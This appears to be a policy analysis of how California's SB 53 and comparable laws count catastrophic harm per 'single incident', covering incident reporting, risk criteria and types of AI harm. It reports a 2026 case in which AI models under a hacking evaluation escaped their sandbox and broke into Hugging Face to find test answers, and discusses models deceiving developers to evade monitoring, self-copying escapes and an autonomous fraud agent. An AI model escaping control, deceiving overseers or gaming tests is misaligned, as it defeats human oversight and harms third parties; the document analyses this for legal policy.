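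Nobody mentioned the phrase at the hearing either, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, a group that sponsored the bill, testified that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's office and other interested parties. If anyone explained the phrase, it was probably during those negotiations. Wiener came close to the subject when a colleague asked about the worst that could happen. He mentioned attacks on banks and the electric grid, then chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves. He said those cases "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill".

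### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 has a separate reporting rule with much lower thresholds. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The table shows the four kinds of incident and how the legislature narrowed them.

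| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission | No harm required | At least one death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm above the threshold of 100 people or $1 billion | Harm above the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model | A death, an injury, or damage to money or property | At least one death or injury |
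| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | No harm required | No harm required, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A single injury can therefore require a report, and so can an act of deception that hurts nobody. But if a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model and hadn't yet used them to hurt anyone, the theft would not be a critical safety incident, though it would have been under the July draft.

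The rule on deception, like the Seveso Directive's provision on near misses, covers a warning sign that appears before any harm. Unlike the Seveso provision, it is compulsory, but it applies to only one kind of behaviour. It excludes a stolen model or a failed safeguard that caused no injury.

Members of the public can also report incidents, although the office doesn't have to review their reports. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary could reveal a pattern of small incidents, but only among those reported.

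### The Hugging Face hack

The first prominent test of the reporting rule came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off and the models confined to a computing environment without internet access. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the hacking test. Mission Local reported that around 1,200 AI agents found a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

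Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI investigated and announced about a week later that its own models were responsible. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

That reading fits the text. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception rule comes closest to applying, since the models got around their developer's controls. But exploiting a software flaw isn't necessarily deceiving the developer, and OpenAI could have argued that the escape happened during a test, although that test was for hacking, not deception.

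The July 2025 draft would probably have required a report. Its rule on loss of control covered financial loss or property damage with no minimum, and Hugging Face presumably had to spend money repairing its systems. SB 1047 might also have applied, because it covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own or a critical failure of technical controls. Wiener called the narrower law a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

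OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) linked the request to the hack. SB 53's required annual review is unlikely to fix the problem because it doesn't have to cover the definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers, which determine who must comply.

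### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had no single-incident limit. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing a crime without meaningful human intervention. Without a single-incident limit, prosecutors would have had a better argument for adding up the 200,000 thefts in the earlier example.

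Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's. The March 2026 amendments adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the 50-casualty threshold and the single-incident rule. New York kept its shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, but reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

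Illinois enacted its own law in 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, compares it with the other two state laws, and all three combine published safety frameworks with incident reporting. Another AEI article, *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company*, found that the Hugging Face hack would not have required a report in any of the three states.

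A federal statute could change this, but in November 2026 *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) described the federal government as still working through similar questions. Under SB 53, if a federal reporting rule is at least as strict as California's, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow it instead.

### The European Union's two rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 separates reporting from planning more clearly than SB 53 does. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one death, serious harm to at least one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

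This still counts harm per incident, but the thresholds are so low that adding incidents together matters much less. If a medical chatbot contributes to 60 deaths in separate conversations, each death can be a serious incident. The regulator might receive 60 reports and notice what they have in common. It would be hard to recognise that the chatbot had contributed to each death, as with heat deaths that look like ordinary heart attacks.

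Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must also assess "systemic risk", which covers effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely. It doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or a specific event. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps companies comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always consider four risks: dangerous weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the harmful manipulation of people. Manipulation could change many people's beliefs over months without any identifiable incident. Under the code, speed can make a risk more serious, but a risk doesn't have to be fast to count.

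The same code sets reporting deadlines by the kind of harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The cybersecurity category includes a model copying its own weights out of the company's control. California requires a company to report the same event as a loss of control only if it causes a death or injury.

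The EU's approach requires more judgement than California's. A company can easily check whether a scenario involves more than 50 casualties, but it could argue for years about whether an effect on "society as a whole" is significant enough to count. The EU's wording gives regulators more room to include gradual harm but leaves companies less certain about what they must do.

### Company definitions of severe harm

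AI companies set their own thresholds before the states did, and some are much higher than California's. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic used similar figures in its first safety policy in 2023. An attack that killed 200 people would exceed California's threshold but fall well short of either company's.

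OpenAI doesn't require the harm to come from one event, but for the risks it tracks most closely, the harm must either be felt immediately or have no feasible remedy. A slow harm can therefore qualify if it is irreversible, but not if people could notice and correct it. This test handles gradual harm more precisely than the phrase "single incident" because it is based on whether there would be time to respond. Its weakness is that people may have time to respond and still fail to, as officials in Flint did for many months.

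The April 2025 version also removed persuasion from the list of closely tracked risks, leaving OpenAI to deal with it through other policies. That September, Google DeepMind instead added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, covering models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. That definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single event.

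SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but some of their promises may still be unenforceable. The law defines a framework as a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk, so a company that also promises to watch for slow manipulation could argue that this promise isn't legally part of the framework.

### Reports and enforcement since January 2026

The public doesn't know how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the first annual summary isn't due until 2027. Snow's statement about the Hugging Face hack is the clearest public sign so far of how the state interprets the thresholds.

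Most known accusations have concerned the duty to follow a framework, which a company can breach without any incident. In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of releasing a model without the safeguards that its own risk rating required. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who thought the company was calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed them. Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing promised risk assessments, including for loss of control, for its latest models. Neither accusation is known to have led to a penalty.

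California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face hack. He argues that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The state's emergency office had decided three months earlier that the hack was too small to report, but a claim about poor safeguards doesn't require 50 casualties. Such a claim could rest on a company's failure to follow its own framework, or on general laws against unfair business practices.

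Bonta and a state senator have also introduced a bill to slow the development of AI and manage its risks, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. The bill is still a proposal.

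## Why these laws count per event

California's AI law counts harm per event, as do American nuclear law, the Seveso Directive, the Stafford Act and most commercial insurance. The table compares the five.

| Regime | What follows | Measure | Aggregation rule | Who decides | Slow-onset harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act (extraordinary nuclear occurrence) | Operators lose some legal defences | Radiation outside the site, plus casualties or losses there | "One or more related happenings" | NRC | Victims must sue without the waivers |
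| Seveso Directive (notification) | A member state reports to the European Commission | Substance released, casualties, homes, habitats or money | The effects of one accident | Member state | Mostly left to pollution permits |
| Stafford Act (major disaster) | Federal aid | Public cost per resident, with other factors | Damage from one incident period | President, after FEMA's recommendation | COVID-19 qualified; heat never has |
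| Commercial insurance | The insurer pays | Money | Losses from one occurrence, which courts count by cause or effect | Insurer, then the courts | Sometimes covered by old policies, often excluded from new ones |
| California's SB 53 (catastrophic risk) | The developer must assess and plan for the risk | Deaths and serious injuries, or property damage | "Single incident", with no definition | Developer, and the state if it enforces the law | Excluded unless it counts as one incident |

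None of the four statutes limits how long an event may last, so slow-onset harm usually misses the threshold for some other reason. FEMA counts only the costs from a set period, the NRC treats a later release as a new incident, and a court may count each victim's exposure separately. Legislators have rarely explained why they count per event, and California's legislators gave no public explanation. Six reasons fit the rules fairly well, but each has a case it doesn't fit easily.

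### Six reasons and their awkward cases

One reason to count per event is that officials can often assess an event quickly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Determination* (1980) on Three Mile Island says objective tests are meant to be usable soon after an accident, so that victims recover their money sooner. After the storms of August 2026, Indiana had its disaster declaration within 14 days of the start of the incident period. But the NRC took almost 13 months to decide on Three Mile Island, including three months before its staff proposed an inquiry. A drought has no moment of impact, yet the Agriculture Department's drought test can give a nearly automatic answer after eight weeks. A quick decision seems to depend more on having a simple measurement that somebody already takes than on having an event.

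Counting per event also separates abnormal harm from the routine effects of a licensed activity. The Code of Federal Regulations describes a substantial nuclear release as "clearly above that which could be anticipated from the conduct of normal activities". Without such a line, an operator could lose its legal defences over releases that the NRC had allowed. The line worked well at Three Mile Island because the return to normal limits gave the accident an end date. It is harder to apply to Rocky Flats, where workers mishandled radioactive waste for years, which was neither normal operation nor a sudden accident. Protecting routine licensed activity is a good reason to ask whether a release was abnormal, but not to ask whether it happened quickly.

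Local capacity is a better reason to care about speed. A hospital that can treat one badly burned patient a week cannot treat 50 in one evening. The Stafford Act depends on this idea. In 2023, Deanne Criswell, then the head of FEMA, told Congress that the agency would judge a request for federal help with extreme heat mainly by whether the heat exceeded state and local capacity, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hurricane Beryl is another example, since no city keeps enough repair crews to reconnect a million people at once.

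In 2026, the federal government judged New Mexico's October storms separately, although Hurricane Polo had left the state with less capacity to deal with them. This fits poorly with a test based on capacity, under which recent losses should lower the threshold for the next disaster. FEMA looks mainly at uninsured costs over a specific period, which are easier to establish for a hurricane than for a heat wave. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this method may partly explain why most declarations have followed sudden hazards that damaged buildings.

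An event can also give a court or an agency a cause tied to a date and a place. At Seveso, researchers could sort residents into zones by the dioxin in the soil because the chemical had come from one plant on one day. Nobody could do this as well for Coldwater Creek, where waste had seeped for decades. Even at Seveso, the researchers could not tell which cancers the dioxin had caused. The harm in Flint also had a date, a place and a cause that nobody seriously disputed, yet it didn't qualify as a major disaster.

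Insurers need to know the most they could lose, and a limit per event helps them calculate it. The pools that covered the first American reactors could offer $60 million because they knew one accident could not cost them more. Insurance can also make accidents less likely. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) point out in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* that a company too small to pay for a catastrophe has less reason to prevent one. If the government makes the company buy insurance, the insurer has a reason to monitor its safety.

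Asbestos is evidence both for and against this reason. Insurers found that they had covered a slow harm without pricing it, and they later excluded it. But limiting the payment for each occurrence had not protected them from thousands of separate occurrences. Insurers need a cap on what they pay, but it doesn't have to be set per event. A limit on total payments in a year protects them better, whether the losses come from one fire or 1,000 leaks.

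The last reason is political. *Safety Standards*, from a textbook by the Dutch university TU Delft, describes both Dutch policy on major industrial hazards and the wider European effort as driven by incidents. For example, France passed its law on technological catastrophes within two years of the 2001 Toulouse explosion. Legislators who write a law after such an event are likely to have a similar one in mind.

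But a series of small accidents can also hold public attention if people can see who is to blame. According to HSE, a member of the British public had about a one in 1.5 million chance a year of dying from the use of gas between 1994 and 1999. The deaths still caused concern, particularly when landlords had put tenants at risk by skipping simple safety checks, and HSE responded with firm enforcement and publicity.

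Public attention explains why these laws count harm per event better than it justifies the practice. Justifying it would require showing that many deaths in one event are worse than the same number spread across separate events, which risk analysts have debated since the 1970s.

### How much worse are deaths that come together?

The simplest formula defines the harm of an accident that kills N people as N^α, where α sets how much the size of the accident matters. If α is 1, only the total number of deaths counts. If α is 2, one accident that kills 100 people has a harm of 100², or 10,000, while 100 accidents that kill one person each have a total harm of 100, so the single accident is 100 times worse. If α is below 1, the separate accidents are worse.

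Rheinberger and Treich define the choice more generally. They compare two situations with the same expected number of deaths but a different spread of possible death tolls. Someone who prefers the narrower spread is "catastrophe averse", and someone who prefers the wider one is "catastrophe accepting".

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three problems. The first has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third will certainly kill 200. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case. Sunstein would deal with the first problem first, because he thinks losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population when he wrote, would be more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

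TU Delft explains a different formula, proposed by a Dutch committee on flood defences, which adds three standard deviations, a measure of spread, to the expected number of deaths. Suppose one system has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing one person, and another has a 0.01 per cent chance of killing 100. Both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year, but their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1. Their scores are about 0.31 and 3.01, so the system that could kill 100 people counts as roughly ten times worse.

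None of these formulas defines an event. Rheinberger and Treich deliberately leave open whether the deaths must share a cause, a place or a time. How deaths are grouped can matter more than α. Suppose a manufacturer's decision to use asbestos kills 5,000 people over 40 years. With α at 2, the harm is 25 million if the decision counts as one event, but 5,000 if each death counts as a separate event. The aggregation rule therefore matters more when a legislator gives more weight to large events.

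There can be good reasons either to separate people's risks of death or to combine them. The US President and Vice President travel separately because losing both would be much worse than losing either. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the opposite advice for a family of four who must fly and know that one of four planes is defective. Each person's chance of dying is the same however they divide themselves, but if they fly together, nobody is likely to be left to mourn the others.

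Regulators have tended to assume that the public is catastrophe averse. In 1975 the NRC wrote that people seemed to accept the harm from many small accidents more readily than the smaller total harm from rare severe ones. Surveys have mostly found the opposite. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 showed catastrophe acceptance, three showed aversion and three were mixed.

In one of these surveys, researchers asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20 per cent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse. Rheinberger's own experiment on road accidents gave an α of 0.84, which would make one crash with 100 deaths about as bad as 48 crashes with one death each. Some participants said that whoever is in charge should answer for repeated small accidents,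 but that a rare large one was a matter of chance.

The studies that did find an aversion to large accidents are relevant to these laws. One was about nuclear accidents, and another questioned 22 senior French officials, some of whom were responsible for local safety. In Sweden, members of the public preferred preventing frequent small road accidents to preventing rare large ones, but officials were evenly split. The people who write and apply thresholds may be more averse to large accidents than the public is.

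Fairness may explain some of the public's answers. In one experiment, 53 people were asked to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. If they gave everyone the same dose, each islander would have a 10 per cent chance of dying. If they gave it all to half the islanders, that half would have a 5 per cent chance and the rest 15 per cent. Ten people would die on average either way. All but one participant chose equal doses, although this slightly increases the chance of an unusually high death toll. They probably cared about treating people equally and not about how much the death toll might vary.

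These surveys are a weak basis for law. The questions were hypothetical, most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and changing the wording could reverse the answers. Acceptance may also reflect a failure to feel the scale of the loss. *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) argues that people value a life highly when it is the only one at risk, but less when it is one of many in a larger tragedy. A person who cannot feel the difference between 1,000 deaths and 2,000 has not necessarily decided that the second thousand matters less. The surveys still undermine the claim that legislators count per event because the public demands it.

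### The Dutch and British criteria

Regulators often show the risk of large accidents on a frequency–number (FN) curve. For each number N, the curve gives the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Suppose a plant has a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 20 people, and a one in a million chance of one that kills 200. For N = 10, both accidents count, so the frequency is about one in 9,900. For N = 100, only the second counts, so the frequency is one in a million.

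A regulator then compares the curve with a criterion line:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, C sets the height of the line, and α sets how steeply it falls. For industrial sites, TU Delft gives the Dutch values as C = 1/1,000 and α = 2. An accident that kills 10 or more people should therefore happen no more than 0.001 / 10² times a year, or once in 100,000 years. For accidents that kill 100 or more, the limit is 100 times lower, at 0.001 / 100² times a year, or once in 10 million years.

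Because the line is steep, the criterion allows fewer deaths per year on average as accidents get larger. It would allow an average of one death every 10,000 years at a plant that could only have ten-death accidents, but one every 100,000 years at a plant that could only have 100-death accidents.

The British criterion is a single point, HSE's limit of one in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 people or more. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of Britain's Seveso sites and since withdrawn, extended that point into a line with α = 1. The table compares this line with the Dutch one.

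| Deaths | Dutch line | British line, if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 2.5 million a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |

The plant in the earlier example would exceed the Dutch line at both 10 and 100 deaths but easily meet the British criterion.

The two criteria have different purposes, so the Dutch system is not necessarily 500 times as strict at 50 deaths. The Dutch line is a reference value. Authorities may allow a plant to exceed it if they give reasons, and they must justify the risk even when the plant stays below it. The British point marks where a risk becomes intolerable, but the regulatory consequences of exceeding it could be mild. HSE estimated that about 50 of some 1,400 British sites exceeded a criterion of this kind, but the withdrawn guidance told inspectors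 not to enforce reductions when the only objection was the risk of many deaths at once.

Regulators in both countries cared about more than the number of dead. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, from the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, defines "group risk" as the yearly chance that a group of people will die at the same time, and treats it as a measure of social disruption. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* also tells inspectors to consider large numbers of people "being killed in one go".

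The Netherlands has since made its system less numerical. The Environment and Planning Act, in force since 2024, replaced the old group-risk test with "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*. Omgevingsweb notes that local authorities must still weigh and justify the risk to groups. Provincie Zuid-Holland, which includes Rotterdam, kept the reference value in its policy rules for the new act.

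California's threshold of more than 50 casualties resembles the British number, but there is no evidence that its legislators took it from HSE.

FN criteria and limits on individual risk can both miss a large death toll spread across many small accidents. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a fault that has a one in 100,000 chance of killing someone each year. The manufacturer can expect one death a century if it sells 1,000 of these cars, but 100 deaths a year if it sells 10 million. The risk to any one driver is the same in both cases, and is a tenth of HSE's limit for the public. No single crash kills 10 people, let alone 50, so only a test that adds up deaths from separate accidents would distinguish the two cases.

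### Objections to the criterion lines

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that FN-line criteria can give unreasonable and inconsistent results. A plant fails if its curve crosses the line at any point, however low the rest of the curve is. On the British line with α = 1, a plant with a one in 9,000 chance a year of killing exactly 100 people fails, because the limit for that many deaths is one in 10,000. It would kill an average of about 1.1 people a century. Another plant could pass by staying just below the line for every number of deaths up to 1,000, even though it would kill an average of about 7.5 people a century.

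*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example of the inconsistency. Suppose accidents that kill N or more people may happen no more than 1/N times a year. One system kills 10 people once every 10 years, and another kills 100 people once a century, so each is exactly at its limit. If a regulator assesses them together and adds their limits, the combined limit is 2/N. Accidents with 10 or more deaths then happen 0.11 times a year, and the limit is 0.2. The combined system is well within the criterion, although neither system has become safer.

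If the regulator instead applied the original line to the pair, they would fail, because 0.11 is more than 0.1. Neither way of combining the systems gives the result that each had alone. An FN criterion therefore needs a rule for aggregating sites as well as deaths, and an operator could benefit from how it draws a site's boundary.

Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise the average harm from accidents. A regulator would multiply the yearly frequency of each possible accident by its harm and add the results. The regulator can still count large accidents as disproportionately bad by setting the harm from N deaths at N^α, with α above 1. The total no longer depends on how the regulator groups the sites.

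HSE accepted in 2001 that the FN method had drawbacks, but found it helpful if used sensibly because there were few alternatives. It later moved closer to the critics' view, telling inspectors that recent research had cast doubt on giving explicit extra weight to large accidents and that they should be guided by the expected number of deaths. That measure would count 50 deaths in one accident the same as 50 in separate accidents. Inspectors still applied it only to major accidents, so it would not have covered a slow leak.

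Dutch policy is also inconsistent. *How safe is safe enough?*, a Dutch thesis on industrial and flood safety, notes that the criteria for industrial sites give extra weight to large death tolls, while the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences count every death equally. The size of the danger doesn't easily explain this difference, since a flood can kill far more people than most chemical accidents.

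Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff make a deeper objection in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), arguing that there is too little justification for measuring an accident's effect on society by any function of the number of deaths, whatever the value of α. Accidents also matter as signals of future trouble. A crash on a familiar railway may kill dozens of people without changing anyone's view of trains, while a minor failure in a new technology may suggest that experts have misunderstood it. Three Mile Island, for example, exposed people to little radiation but caused anxiety across the country.

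A legislator could reply that deaths are much easier to count than signals. A company can check whether an attack might kill more than 50 people, but it would struggle to predict how the public will interpret the attack. The law can also deal with signals separately. Under the Seveso Directive, for example, states are asked to report instructive near misses. And at the scale of Sunstein's first problem, the number of deaths matters in itself. Rheinberger and Treich note that an extreme event could destroy the courts and insurers that normally deal with harm.

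These replies justify keeping a numerical threshold for some purposes, but they don't show that it should be the only threshold. The signal argument also points to another disadvantage for slow harm. An explosion makes it obvious that something has failed, but the first deaths from a slow leak may look like ordinary illness, so people may not receive the signal until most of the harm has happened.

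### Exceptions to counting per event

Most of the regimes relax the per-event rule in some way. Some let a single event last a long time, as the Paris Convention's "same origin" rule and FEMA's incident period for COVID-19 do. This can cover slow harm without changing the threshold, but someone has to decide that the losses belong to the same event.

Other laws, such as the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, add up losses from separate events over a fixed period. This works well for repeated losses, but it can still exclude small ones if each event must first meet its own minimum. Europe's pollution register has no minimum for each release, so it is better suited to a steady leak.

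The drought test counts dry weeks and the Seveso planning duties depend on tonnage, so both rely less on events. Officials can apply them before the full harm has appeared, but somebody must first have recognised the danger and chosen a way to measure it. That is easier for dry soil and chlorine, which people have studied for generations, than for a new kind of harm.

Victims of a slow harm that meets none of these rules may still be able to sue. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said Congress intended ordinary state law to apply to accidents that are not extraordinary. Lawsuits work poorly for cancer patients near Coldwater Creek, because a typical patient could not prove that the waste caused the cancer. They work better for property damage, as at Rocky Flats, though they can still take decades.

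A regulator can use permits to limit a factory's daily releases before anyone falls ill. But permits cover only the substances and activities the regulator has thought to restrict. Special statutes such as the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act can help when both lawsuits and permits have failed, but victims may wait decades for one.

Heat has no equivalent of these. A heat wave has no licensed operator, there is usually no company to sue, and Congress has created no compensation fund for victims. FEMA can help communities prepare for heat without a disaster declaration, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it needs one to help the families of people who die with funeral costs.

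## Which AI harms fit an event-based threshold

Most harm from AI, unlike harm from a heat wave, involves a company that somebody can regulate or sue. How well an event-based threshold fits the harm depends on how the damage reaches people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from widespread use across society. But a criminal could misuse a model to black out a city in one night or to cheat people one at a time for a year, so a legislator can't tell from those categories whether there will be an event to count.

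### Four kinds of harm

Some AI harms would be single events with a known date. If an AI system attacked a power grid and hospitals lost electricity, investigators would know when the harm began and roughly how far it spread.

Other harm consists of many separate injuries with one cause. Suppose doctors in hundreds of towns use the same model to check prescriptions, and the model confuses two units of measurement. Over three months, 80 patients die, no more than one in any town.

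Slow-onset harm from AI could include growing dependence or weakened institutions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines overreliance to include emotional or material dependence on AI systems, which can weaken social ties. Its definition of lost human agency covers people who hand key decisions to AI systems until they can no longer shape their own lives. Both harms would develop too gradually to be dated to a particular day.

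Finally, people may lose control of a model before it injures anyone. A model might copy itself to servers that its developer can't reach, then do nothing visible for months.

The table applies the six reasons for counting per event to these examples.

| Reason to count per event | Attack on a power grid | Faulty prescription checker | Growing dependence | Escaped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick assessment | Yes, the outage is obvious | Only after someone connects the deaths | No | Yes, if the developer notices |
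| Separates abnormal from routine | Yes | Yes, once someone finds the fault | No, normal use does the harm | Yes |
| Strain on local capacity | Severe | Slight, since victims are scattered | Gradual | None at first |
| Provable cause | Usually, though attackers may hide | Good for the fault, harder for each death | Poor | Good, if records survive |
| Insurers can cap the loss | Yes | Only if all the deaths are one event | No | Yes, but there may be little to insure yet |
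| Public attention | High | Low until someone sees the pattern | Low | High, if anyone discloses it |

The power grid case fits all six reasons, and the dependence case fits none of them well. The prescription checker falls between them because an engineer would see its fault as a clear event, but a hospital sees one death that looks like an ordinary complication. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that if one model threatened hundreds of people through separate channels and at different times, their deaths might not arise from a "single incident". Deaths caused by the prescription checker would fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk anyway, because a mistaken calculation is not a listed crime, an escape from control or help with a weapon.

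A model's escape has the date and cause that an event-based threshold needs, but it may not have caused any damage yet. SB 53's two main duties, planning and reporting, treat escapes differently. A large developer must plan for an escape that could foreseeably kill more than 50 people in one incident, even if no model has ever escaped. But if a model does escape, the developer generally doesn't have to report it until someone is hurt. A casualty threshold therefore works better for planning, which concerns harm that might happen, than for reporting a dangerous event that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

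### One fraud and a million victims

Suppose an AI agent, acting without human oversight, defrauds a million people of $1,500 each. The total loss of $1.5 billion exceeds California's threshold of $1 billion in property loss. The act is also on the state's list, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection includes "theft by false pretense" in its summary of the definition. The remaining question is whether the frauds count as one incident or many.

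Under the cause test from insurance law, the agent's plan is the cause, so there is one incident of $1.5 billion. Under the effects test, there are a million incidents of $1,500 each. SB 53 requires a "single incident" but has no rule for choosing between these counts or other possible ones.

| How someone might count | Number of incidents | Loss in each |
|---|---|---|
| By cause: one agent with one plan | 1 | $1.5 billion |
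| By version: the developer updates the agent halfway through | 2 | $750 million |
| By copy: 1,000 copies of the agent each cheat 1,000 people | 1,000 | $1.5 million |
| By effect: each victim is separate | 1,000,000 | $1,500 |

Only the first count exceeds $1 billion. A time limit would also split the total into smaller events. If the agent stole $6 million a day for 250 days, a 72-hour clause like those in storm insurance would group no more than $18 million into one event.

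The best argument for a single incident is that the effects test would make the reference to theft almost useless. Few victims have $1 billion to lose, so if every victim is a separate incident, theft could exceed the threshold only when a model robbed a government, a very large company or an extremely rich person. The statute also refers to a model "engaging in conduct", and a person can engage in one course of conduct for months. But the developer could point to the deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct" and argue that the word "single" has to exclude something.

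The argument for a single event under the cause test looks stronger if one agent ran one plan than if 1,000 customers each started their own copy and the copies independently arrived at the same fraud. The copies' shared training would still be a common cause, but General Electric's use of asbestos in its turbines was also a common cause, and New York's highest court counted each person's exposure separately.

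Every victim would have lost $1,500 whichever count a court chose, but the developer must report the fraud to the state if it is one incident and generally needn't if it is a million. The count also determines whether a large developer should have assessed the risk of such a fraud in advance.

### What is known about chatbots and suicide

The best-documented diffuse harm attributed to AI is the harm families say chatbots have done to young people. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide. He had been talking to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Google was also a defendant. Lawyers argued that it shared responsibility because Character.AI's founders had built the underlying technology while working there.

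In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that the surviving claims included wrongful death. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the judge accepted that the app could be a product under product liability law because the claim arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

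That reasoning affects whether deaths can be aggregated. A court using the cause test would have some reason to group deaths caused by a defect in the app, because every user faced the same defect, whereas deaths caused by harmful ideas in separate conversations each have their own cause. But the judge was deciding whether the case could continue, not whether the defect existed or had caused the boy's death.

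No trial answered those questions. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the two companies had agreed in principle to settle several families' cases without admitting liability. The families came from states including Colorado, Texas and New York, and some cases concerned psychological harm rather than a death. OpenAI faced similar suits at the time and denied that its products were responsible for the death of a 16-year-old in California.

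OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users the month this was published, according to the company's chief executive, so the share corresponds to about 1.2 million people a week.

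The figure measures how often distressed people use ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT caused their distress. Some of these people may have been suicidal before they used it, and some may have received help from it. The count is also uncertain, because OpenAI warns that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases. Suppose 1,000 people in a million are planning suicide, and the company's system finds 900 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 999 people by mistake, more than half of all the people it flagged.

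The same document has better evidence that one design decision affects many people. After a model update, the rate of replies about self-harm and suicide that fell short of OpenAI's standards dropped by an estimated 65 per cent. On a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, the new model met the standards 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the old one. An engineer could therefore reasonably treat the old model's poor replies as a single fault. But OpenAI did not measure deaths, and the clinicians who judged the replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

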